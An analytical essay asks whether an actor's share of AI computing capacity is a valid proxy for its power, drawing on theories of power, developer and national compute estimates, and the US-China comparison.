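# Is Share of Compute a Valid Measure of Power Derived from AI?

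## What is compute share, and what would make it a valid measure of power?

Compute share is one actor's portion of all the AI computing capacity in a stated group, such as the countries of the world or the leading AI developers. "Compute" means the processing capacity of AI chips, or the number of calculations done with them. Analysts often treat compute share as a proxy for power because chips, unlike power, can be counted. They reason that an actor with more chips will build better AI, use more of it, and so get more of what it wants. Some researchers build this assumption into their models. For example, *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) assumes that a nation's total computing rate determines its national power in AI, and leaves improvements in training methods out of scope.

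Suppose the world has 100 identical AI chips, split between two companies or two countries, A and B. A has 80 chips and B has 20, so A's compute share is 80 percent, four times B's.

Even here, the answer depends on whose compute is counted in the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reports that most of the world's AI compute is probably outside the frontier companies, which develop the most capable models. If so, a frontier developer's share of the frontier total is more than double its share of the world total.

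### What the chips do

AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations side by side. A modern AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, and both making it and using it come down to multiplying and adding them. The unit of account is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, counts any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, which are roughly what a layperson would call decimals. FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s a rate of work per second, and the two connect as follows:

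FLOP done = number of chips × rated FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that it reaches on a real job. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training on Nvidia's H800 chip. At 30 percent, a thousand of these chips, each with a rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, would perform about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP in thirty days.

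Stocks of AI chips mix many kinds, so analysts convert them into a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides a chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 chip, rated at 1,299 trillion, counts as about two-thirds of an H100. Because the method uses rated speed, an idle chip counts as much as a busy one.

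Developers use compute for training, experiments and inference. In training, they adjust a model's numbers against large amounts of data until it performs well. Before that, they run experiments to see which methods are worth a full training run. Inference is running a finished model, whether to answer a question or to carry out a long task.

The final training run uses a fairly small share of a developer's compute. Denain and Wu estimate that it accounted for about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Their estimates for two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, are 12 and 23 percent. These are shares of spending, and the shares of actual FLOP may differ because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. The figures also exclude inference, which used roughly half of OpenAI's compute by 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the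 AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Any comparison between A and B depends on how each splits its compute between research and serving customers. Suppose A has 80 chips and B has 20. If A needs 60 chips to serve customers, it has 20 left for research, and B can use the same number for research if it serves no customers. Their shares of total compute would still be 80% and 20%.

### What counts as power

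For power, a definition from 1957 remains a good starting point. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, held that one actor has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do what it would not otherwise do. He expressed the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

Dahl gave the example of a student who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, and the professor's power in this matter, M, is 0.98. If the student had planned to read the book anyway, M would be zero, whatever the professor could threaten.

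Resources enter this account as what Dahl called the base of power. A base is inert: somebody has to exploit it, through a threat, a promise or actual use. To compare two actors' bases is to compare their power only on the supposition that a difference in bases will produce a difference in how others respond. Compute is a base in this sense, and the case for compute share rests on that supposition. (Political scientists have long argued over whether to define power by resources or by outcomes; the definition here goes by outcomes.)

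An actor can also have power by shaping events without giving anyone orders. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition to AI and describe power as the ability to secure favoured outcomes, even when others resist. Domhoff, in *Basics of Studying Power*, separates collective power, a group's capacity to reach its common goals, from distributive power, which concerns who has power over whom. If A and B both double their chips, each can do more than before but their shares stay the same, so a share can at best measure distributive power.

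Distributive power also can't all be measured on one scale. Dahl compared his own power with that of the New Haven police. He could get ten reluctant students to come to a Friday examination, and the police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought any answer to the question of who had more power would be arbitrary. A figure of 80 percent therefore needs to come with a statement of whose behaviour is at stake and in what matter. Three settings come up most often with AI.

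One kind of power is market power, which the OECD's *The Evolving Concept of Market Power in the Digital Economy* (2022) defines as a firm's ability to keep prices above a competitive level, or quality below it. Technical leadership does not guarantee market power. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that the number of developers offering the best combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and that a developer typically keeps its place among them for only a few months. Even with 80 chips, A has little market power if its customers can quickly switch to B.

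A state often has power over another state that depends on it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, traces this idea to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large state can steer trade toward smaller partners and then exploit their reliance on it. If state B's ministries and factories run on models hosted in state A's data centres, A can threaten to cut them off. The strength of that threat depends on B's alternatives, which a count of A's chips doesn't measure.

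The last setting is a single state, where a president, an army or a company's leadership may gain power over everyone else. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes how a small group with a large AI workforce might seize a government without the human helpers that coups have always needed. This danger depends on who within the country directs the chips and the models, and very little on the country's share of world compute. The settings affect one another. *Artificial Intelligence* cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that a firm that dominates its market has more money to spend on political influence and more reason to want it. But an analyst who has shown that a company dominates a market still has to show separately that it has political influence.

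### From chips to control

Five links connect a stock of chips to any of these kinds of power.

| Link | What it is | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | The chips an actor has at its disposal | Someone else, such as a cloud provider or a government, decides what the chips do. |
| Effective compute | Raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the actor's methods | One actor's methods get more out of each FLOP than another's. |
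| Capability | What the actor's best models can do | Each further increase in compute buys less, or the actor lacks the data and skilled people to use it well. |
| Deployed AI work | The tasks that running models actually carry out | The actor lacks spare chips for inference, or users who will let the models do the work. |
| Control over outcomes | Getting one's way where others want something different | Other people and institutions resist, or have AI of their own that is good enough. |

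A developer may not fully control the compute it uses. Epoch AI notes that virtually all the chips OpenAI and Anthropic use belong to their cloud partners. Where a partner runs a developer's models for the partner's own customers, the developer may be unable to move those chips to research.

At the second link, the usual measure is an efficiency multiplier, which is how many times more raw compute a baseline developer would need to get the same result. OpenAI's GPT-5 shows why methods matter. It was a stronger model than the earlier GPT-4.5, yet its final training run used less compute. However, Epoch AI adds that GPT-5 probably used more compute in total when experiments are included. The case is therefore evidence against judging developers by their final training runs, but much weaker evidence against judging them by all the compute they use.

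The third link also depends partly on people and ideas. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the inventors of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had about as much data and compute as was available before. The paper still describes the amount of compute used as one of the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact, all else equal.

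Compute is used twice, first to make a model and then to run copies of it. Suppose A has four times as many chips as B, but B obtains a model exactly as good as A's. If both devote the same fraction of their chips to inference, A can still run four times as many copies. A therefore keeps an advantage where the quantity of AI work decides the outcome.

The final link depends least on chips. Powerful people will fight to keep what they have, and 80,000 Hours notes that having very good AI does not automatically put anyone in charge of key institutions. Stead and Hobbs distinguish access to AI from the advantage an actor gains by combining it with something else. In their example, a government combines AI with an existing security apparatus to repress its citizens. An actor with B's 20 chips and a police force may have more control within its borders than an actor with A's 80 chips and no police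 force.

A loss at one link in the chain does not always distort the comparison between actors. If A has four times as much chip capacity as B and each wastes two-thirds of its capacity, A still has four times as much effective compute. Compute share is a poor proxy mainly when the actors differ in something other than chips, or when a fourfold lead at one link becomes a much smaller or larger lead at the next.

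### Four tests of a proxy

Compute share can be valid only under a particular interpretation and in a particular context of use. *The argument-based approach to validity* (Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about measures of health. Domhoff explains that an indicator of power has only a probabilistic relation to power, so a single case in which the actor with fewer chips prevails does not invalidate compute share as a proxy. Its validity for a given use depends on how often and how badly it misleads. Compute share has four such uses.

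The least demanding test is whether compute share ranks actors correctly. It passes if the actor with more chips also has more power, by whatever margin. Suppose A has 80 chips and B has 20, but B's methods get twice as much from each chip. In units of what A gets from one chip, effective compute is then 80 for A and 40 for B, so the ranking holds. B would need more than a fourfold advantage in methods to reverse the ranking by effective compute. The test is much harder to pass when the actors are nearly equal. If A has 52 chips and B has 48, a 10 percent advantage in methods is enough to put B ahead.

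Measuring the size of the gap is a harder test, and compute share fails it after the same doubling. A's share of effective compute is 67 percent rather than 80, and its lead is twofold rather than fourfold. Later links in the chain may shrink the gap further if each increase in compute adds less capability, or widen it if customers flock to whichever model is slightly better. Dahl's problem of scale also applies, because "four times as powerful" has no clear meaning until the analyst names an outcome to measure, such as the price a company can charge or the concessions a state can extract.

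A measure that misstates the size of a gap can still be good at showing how the gap changes over time. Suppose A has 80 chips and B has 20, but B's chips are always worth double. If B buys 20 more, A's share falls from 80 to 67 percent in raw compute and from 67 to 50 percent in effective compute. Raw share overstates A's lead but correctly shows it shrinking. Raw share can miss a change in the gap, however, when its bias changes. If B's methods improve while nobody buys a chip, A's raw share stays at 80 percent even though B is catching up.

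Compute share can give early warning of a shift in power because a developer must have chips before it can train a model, and a model before it can deploy one. The warning fails if the shift begins elsewhere, for instance with a discovery in B's laboratory. It also fails if developers acquire compute after they succeed. Epoch AI attributes the rapid growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to their growth in revenue and funding, which suggests that compute is partly a result of a strong position as well as a cause of one. Compute share could therefore rank companies accurately by power and still give little notice of the next change in the ranking.

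All four jobs get harder once actors know that others judge them by their chips. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A government that wants to look strong can buy chips that it lacks the electricity or engineers to use. A government that faces restrictions has a reason to hide chips instead, and Sastry and colleagues say that controls on compute encourage diversion, evasion and circumvention. If B hides half of its 20 chips, an outside analyst will count 80 chips for A and 10 for B, and put A's share at 89 percent instead of 80, though neither side has gained or lost anything.

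## Why do analysts treat compute as a sign of power?

Much of the case for judging AI actors by their chips comes from work on a different question, how governments could regulate AI. In 2018, Tim Hwang was among the first to point to compute as a means of regulation, and Sastry and colleagues set out the full argument in 2024. They asked which ingredient of AI a regulator could control. A developer needs data, algorithms and compute, as well as skilled people to combine them, and the paper rates each ingredient on four properties.

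| Ingredient | Easy to detect | Easy to withhold | Easy to measure | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Compute is detectable because large AI data centres occupy big buildings and can draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because chips have known specifications. Talent is much harder to quantify, and citation counts, for example, favour older researchers. The supply chain is concentrated because TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

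Compute is also rivalrous, meaning that while one actor uses a chip, nobody else can. This is why it makes sense to speak of a share of compute. If one actor publishes an algorithm, others can have all of it too, so a "share of the world's algorithms" would mean very little.

Of the four properties, excludability comes closest to power in Dahl's sense, since an actor that can withhold chips can threaten to do so. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares compute with oil, which the United States stopped selling to Japan in 1941. However, this power belongs to those who control chip production, and they need not own many chips themselves.

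The other properties make compute easy to count and regulate, but not necessarily important. Sastry and colleagues argue for its importance partly from history. Since about 2010, the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled roughly every six months, and the first teams to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 either had a lot of compute or had large grants from organisations that did. As further evidence, IAPS reports that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries.

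The essay also answers John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who argued that a scarcity of chips had pushed Chinese companies to innovate. It argues that if having less compute were an advantage overall, countries would tax AI chip imports and companies would sell off the chips they have, but both are doing the opposite. This is a good reply to the claim that scarcity helps, but it shows only that actors want more compute than they have, which could be true even if each extra chip added little to their power.

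Sastry and colleagues propose using public information about compute to estimate what companies and states can do with AI. They expect this information to show roughly who has a lot of compute, and they consider compute a good guide to general-purpose frontier systems but not to narrow ones. This modest use of the proxy would identify the likely leaders but not measure how far ahead they are.

### One good model or a whole economy

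Lennart Heim, a lead author on that paper, made a bolder argument a year later in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese developers to match American models within the year, but thought this would matter less than people feared. He compared compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many units, try out many new products or spread its fixed costs over large sales. Similarly, a country with few chips can match its rival on one model by concentrating them there, but it can't support as many frontier companies or deploy AI as widely.

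The commentary puts the American share of total compute at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12 percent. Suppose that building a frontier model takes 4 percent of the world's compute. After each country has built one, the United States has 73 percent left for other uses and China has 8 percent. The United States then has about nine times as much compute left as China, whereas it started with 6.4 times as much. Compute share would therefore understate the American lead, although the difference shrinks if several American companies each build their own model.

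Heim then compares AI systems in operation to virtual employees. He writes that the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, can run proportionally more of them in drug discovery, logistics and AI research. The shares in the commentary's chart give a ratio closer to six. The advantage holds even if both countries' models are equally good, so it is a stronger argument for using compute share as a measure of power than any claim about who has the best model.

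This argument depends on the step about which Sastry and colleagues were least confident. They note that the relationship between the compute used to run AI and its impact is less clear than that between training compute and capability, because some uses matter far more than others. Ten times as many virtual employees will not give a country ten times the influence if most of them do work that its rivals can easily do without. Heim himself says the United States will have the advantage only if it actually puts AI to work throughout its economy.

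### A company and its rival agree

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the developer of the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient in developing AI. It describes compute as essential on each of the four fronts where it sees the United States and China competing: the intelligence of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, will produce 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

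The paper's most important claim in support of the proxy is that better algorithms do not make up for a shortage of chips. Developers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". If this is right, actors with more compute tend to have better algorithms too, and an analyst who counts only chips will usually still rank actors correctly. Anthropic also writes that talent, data and algorithms are irrelevant if compute is insufficient. This implies that an actor below some level of compute cannot compete, but it is little help in comparing two actors who are both above that level.

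Anthropic describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States tightens its export controls, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, it does not, and Chinese developers stay only a few months behind by using smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). China then shifts the balance of power in its favour by adopting AI faster, despite its weak chip industry and slightly worse models.

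Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument because it competes with Chinese developers, and the measures it recommends, tighter export controls and action against distillation, would hold them back. Five months later, it also filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a step towards selling shares to the public, and investors will care how durable its lead is. The argument could still be right, but these interests are a reason to look for support from someone who doesn't share them.

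Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that differences in compute explain all the visible differences between China and the US in talent, models and applications (Zhang, *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*). His remarks come from a transcript of the meeting that spread across Chinese social media in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but an institution that invested in DeepSeek vouched for its contents, according to China's National Business Daily (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*).

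Liang said that the world's largest models use about 800 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at a time, while China's largest use tens of billions. To train a model the size of the world's largest, he said, DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's, not counting any used for research. It could not afford this even if it spent all of the 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) it was raising. He added that when people in Silicon Valley say making models bigger no longer brings worthwhile gains, they are describing a limit that Chinese developers have never had enough compute to reach.

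Zhang also reports Liang's estimate that DeepSeek trails the American leaders by 12 to 18 months with about one-twentieth of their compute. DeepSeek is behind, as its compute share would predict, but the lag is short for a twentyfold difference in compute. The estimate is therefore evidence that compute share can rank developers, but much weaker evidence that it can measure the distance between them.

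Liang has interests too, since he was speaking to people whose money would buy chips. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has since sought more funds, partly to expand its computing capacity. A founder in that position would rather blame a shortage of chips, which investors can fix, than a shortage of ability. So Anthropic and DeepSeek agree despite being rivals, but each has its own reason to stress compute.

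His other answers are also less sweeping. In The Low Down newsletter's translation, he says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling data, which means preparing examples for models to learn from. He blames the shortage of good labelled data on its cost in one answer, but in another he says that the limit is time and that neither money nor chips would speed things up. He also says that research on how models could keep learning after training, which he considers the next big step, needs mostly ideas and very few chips.

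### The feedback loop

Compute share would be more than a snapshot if having compute today helped an actor to get more of it tomorrow. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes such a loop in Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. It works roughly as follows:

1. A developer uses compute for experiments and training, and gets a better model.
2. The better model attracts customers, and the developer uses more compute to serve them.
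3. The customers bring in revenue.
4. The developer spends the revenue on more compute.

Friar's evidence is that OpenAI's compute and revenue grew together. Compute is in gigawatts (GW) of electrical capacity, revenue is annualised, and the last column is simple division.

| Year | Compute | Revenue | Revenue per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
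| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Friar takes this to mean that compute limits revenue, and believes that more compute would have brought in customers faster. Three years of data from one company cannot establish that, since OpenAI would also have bought more chips if demand was growing for other reasons. But Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an outside analysis, also describes the limit as real, explaining that a developer short of capacity has to restrict usage, delay new customers or buy compute elsewhere, perhaps at a higher price.

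The loop also includes efficiency gains, because better models can help companies get more output from the chips they already have. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model helped rewrite the software that serves its models, and cut serving costs by 20 percent.

The argument that revenue in turn buys more compute is weaker than it looks. By November 2025, OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to compute while earning about $13 billion a year (Fortune, 2025), or more than a century of revenue at that rate. Anthropic has roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and $131 billion on hand. Investors who expect future revenue are paying for much of the new compute, and they can change their minds. They can also back a developer that has few chips, as DeepSeek's investors did.

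A large stock of compute becomes a financial burden if demand falls. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay for its compute while its customers are free to leave. Liang expects that demand will eventually limit sales to businesses with today's technology, and 李 and 温 quote him as saying that further price cuts would hardly increase the use of DeepSeek's models. OpenAI, by contrast, cut the price of one model by 80 percent in July 2026, on the theory that cheaper AI makes more work worth doing.

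Even a loop that works perfectly doesn't have to widen the leader's share. Suppose A has 80 chips and B has 20, every chip earns the same revenue, and both companies spend the same fraction of it on new chips. Both then grow at the same rate, so A's share stays at 80 percent. For its share to rise, A must earn more per chip than B or attract more outside money per chip. It might do so by spreading the cost of a model over more customers, as in Heim's factory. OpenAI's figures don't clearly show this effect, since its revenue per gigawatt barely changed while its compute grew more than ninefold. The loop is therefore a reason to expect large shares to last, which supports using compute share as a proxy for power, but separate evidence is needed to show that those shares will keep growing.

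### A proxy for danger and a proxy for power

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that American policymakers rely too heavily on compute as a measure of AI risk. The "mirage" is the belief that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on how much compute was used to train it. In their account, this belief took hold after researchers found that larger training runs gave predictably better language models, which made compute a practical bottleneck at the frontier. Officials also needed something they could inspect and license, and chips met that need. In 2023 a presidential order singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By then, policymakers were using a bottleneck for research as a proxy for the risk that someone would turn AI into a weapon.

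Gupta and Reddie give examples of military AI that falls far below any such threshold. Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on devices with roughly one-fourteenth the power of Nvidia's H200 chip. Researchers have also found a Chinese dataset for training a model to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

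These cases are strong evidence against using training compute to decide which systems are dangerous, because a threshold fails whenever a dangerous system falls below it. They are weaker evidence against compute share as a measure of power, because that measure covers everything an actor can do with its chips, and an actor with many chips can train small models as well as large ones. Gupta and Reddie say they do not consider compute irrelevant.

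Part of their argument does apply to the claim about power. They describe wars in which a drone costing thousands of dollars destroys equipment costing millions, and argue that a country can exploit this without matching American investment in compute. If cheap guided weapons can keep a navy away from a coast, the country that owns the navy loses some of its power over the defender, whatever their shares of world compute, because the defender needs only enough AI for those weapons. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens or how much of the effect comes from AI, so it shows that compute share can mislead about military power, but not by how much.

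The same paper gives a reason to think compute does bring power through regulation. When rules depend on training runs and data centres, regulators need evidence that only a few companies can supply, which gives those companies influence over which risks the regulators examine. Some of the political power that comes with compute may therefore exist because governments decided to base regulation on it.

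## How does the answer change with whose compute is counted, and how?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 28 percent of the compute of the five leading American developers and 10 to 15 percent of the world's, but it owned almost no chips itself. Anyone who quotes a compute share has chosen whether to count by owner, user or location, and has chosen a total, a unit and which uses to include.

### Owners and users

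Most AI chips belong to hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest fleets of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter of the total, or around five million H100-equivalents, and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 percent. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave own much of the rest. About 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support in their national interest, but companies appear to own most of these projects, according to Epoch AI.

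Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips, Epoch AI also estimated how much compute each leading developer used at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned it. The last column is each developer's share of the sum of the five medians.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
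| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is too small to be sure of. Even if the other four medians were exactly right, OpenAI's share would range from 22 to 33 percent across its interval.

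OpenAI's share of the world total is harder to estimate because chips take time to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were in operation, depending on how long installation takes. OpenAI's 1.74 million is 15 percent of the lower estimate, 11 percent of the higher one and 9 percent of the total sold.

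A company can own much more compute than its AI laboratory uses, as Google did. Epoch AI estimates that 69 percent of the five million H100-equivalents Google owned were running, and assigns 46 percent of those, or about 1.6 million, to DeepMind. The other running chips served Google's cloud customers and its other products. Google owned almost three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but DeepMind may have had less than OpenAI did. The 46 percent involves a lot of guesswork, and the true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

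An owner can also change the users' shares by renting out its chips. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a competitor of its own AI division. On the end-2025 figures, that would raise Anthropic's share of the five from 19 to 24 percent and cut SpaceXAI's from 10 to 5 percent, even though no chips would move or change owners.

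These estimates also go out of date quickly. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a developer that stopped adding chips would lose about 70 percent of its share within a year. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's only threefold, so the table probably understates Anthropic's present position.

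### What the chips are used for

Counting only research compute may change the order of the developers. OpenAI kept half of its compute for research in 2025, or roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI infers from the research spending of Google's parent company that DeepMind had something like a million, so DeepMind may have led on research compute even if it came second overall. Anthropic put most of its compute into research and training, so it was closer to OpenAI in research compute than in total compute.

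Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI used, but some analysts estimated in mid-2025 that 50 to 60 percent of its chips ran recommender systems, which select the posts and advertisements that people see. Epoch AI leaves these chips out because it wants to compare developers of frontier models. However, they may be Meta's most important chips for assessing its power over advertisers or over what its users read. Meta can also move some of them to frontier research, and it shifted its priorities in that direction in late 2025.

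Cloud companies also run other developers' models for their own customers, which complicates the count. Epoch AI includes this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, but excludes it for OpenAI, which did not. Counting it for OpenAI could raise the company's total by up to 25 percent, and its lead over Anthropic from about 1.5 times to as much as 1.8 times. The larger ratio would be a fair measure of how widely people use each company's models, but a poor measure of what OpenAI controls.

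### Rated speed and useful work

Many jobs run far below the rated speed on which the H100-equivalent is based. A language model writes its answer a small piece at a time. For each piece, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory again, and it may do only a little arithmetic with each one. The processor then spends much of its time waiting for data, so its speed is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. If A's chip has three times the rated speed of B's but the same memory bandwidth, the two may write text equally fast, even though A's counts as three times as much compute. Training depends more on rated speed, because the chip processes a lot of text at once and does more arithmetic each time it reads a parameter.

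No single rate for converting between Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the older H200 fits every job. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that the two were nearly equal on many inference jobs, but that Blackwell had a 1.5-fold advantage in training and up to a fivefold advantage on the inference jobs that suit it best.

Rated speed can also understate what new chips add. Capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. An actor that can buy the newest chips may therefore have a larger share of the world's capacity for running agents than of its total rated speed.

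Analysts who can't count chips often use electricity or spending instead, and these can give different answers. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 74 percent as much power capacity as OpenAI and 68 percent as many H100-equivalents, but over the full year it spent only 42 percent as much on cloud compute. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and that its chips may be cheaper. The power figure for Anthropic is also less reliable, since it comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors.

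### The United States and China

All of these choices affect the comparison between countries, which matters most to governments. By location, the United States is far ahead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports that it had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. But companies can use chips located in other countries. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies rent chips in data centres abroad, and may even build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

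*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan 2026, Institute for Progress) estimates that the United States has 11 times as much compute as China when compute is counted by location, and 8.1 times as much when it is counted by user. If the American total is the same on both counts, Chinese users have about 36 percent more compute than is located in China.

Pilz and Khan also compare developers. The top five American developers have on average about 10 times the compute of the top five Chinese developers, with an interval of 6 to 18. The ratio is only 6.2 when measured by memory bandwidth. The Chinese developers' chips must have about 1.6 times as much bandwidth per unit of rated speed, so their disadvantage in running models is smaller than a comparison by rated speed implies.

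The compute gap between two individual developers can be even smaller. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about 9 times as much compute as China, but that one leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. The laboratory ratio depends heavily on which Chinese developer is chosen, since Liang put DeepSeek's compute at about one-twentieth of the American leaders'.

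The table turns each ratio into China's share of the two sides' combined compute.

| What is compared | US to China | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned by five US hyperscalers and by all Chinese companies | about 14 to 1 | 7% | Epoch AI |
| Chips located in each country | 11 to 1 | 8% | Pilz and Khan |
| Top five developers, by rated speed | 10 to 1 | 9% | Pilz and Khan |
| Chips used by each country | 8.1 to 1 | 11% | Pilz and Khan |
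| Top five developers, by memory bandwidth | 6.2 to 1 | 14% | Pilz and Khan |
| One leading developer from each country | 3.5 to 1 | 22% | Parrack |

The United States leads in every count, but the size of its lead varies fourfold, partly because the counts differ in date and method as well as in definition. Readers can learn little about the gap from a ratio quoted without its definition. For instance, Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts US compute at roughly seven times China's, which is close to some of these counts and half of another.

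Smuggling introduces error whichever definition is used. Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out chips that reached China in breach of American export controls. Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis say, based on their data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. Part of their evidence is that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are worth 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it ships them, so goods that pass through a country such as Malaysia appear as trade from Taiwan to China only in China's figures. Some of these servers contain no AI chips, but the prices of those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia suggest that many do.

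If the smuggled chips are as efficient as OpenAI's, 1.5 gigawatts is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is more than the roughly 1 million that Epoch AI counted for all Chinese companies at the end of 2025, and adding it would cut the ownership ratio from 14 to 1 to about 6 to 1. The real correction is smaller, because some of the chips arrived in 2026, when American companies were also adding to their stock. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought smuggling was unlikely to close much of the gap. American companies do still appear to lead, but the count could substantially understate the Chinese ownership share.

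Some of the compute that Chinese companies use is also easy to take away. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against renting American chips in overseas data centres to Chinese AI developers. The same month, Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners to keep 51 percent of their business non-Chinese. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement against rentals and smuggling, together with an end to licensed sales of H200 chips, would double the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese companies in 2027, from 6 to 12. This ratio mixes a count by location with a count by user. If the American total stays the same, doubling the ratio means halving what Chinese companies can use. A Chinese developer's user share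 therefore shows what it can do today, but part of that share depends on American permission.

### Choosing a count

The research compute available to a single project is the most useful figure for judging who will build the best model next. A national share doesn't show how a country's compute is divided among projects. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts numbers on Heim's point that a country can concentrate its chips. It says that if China pooled 10 of its expected 15 percentage points of world compute in one national project, it could rival American companies that split a much larger total.

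National totals that count compute by who uses it are better for questions about economic or military output, such as Heim's comparison of virtual workforces, because the work of separate companies adds up to a national total. These totals should be measured in inference capacity, since a chip's rated speed isn't a good enough guide to how fast it runs trained models.

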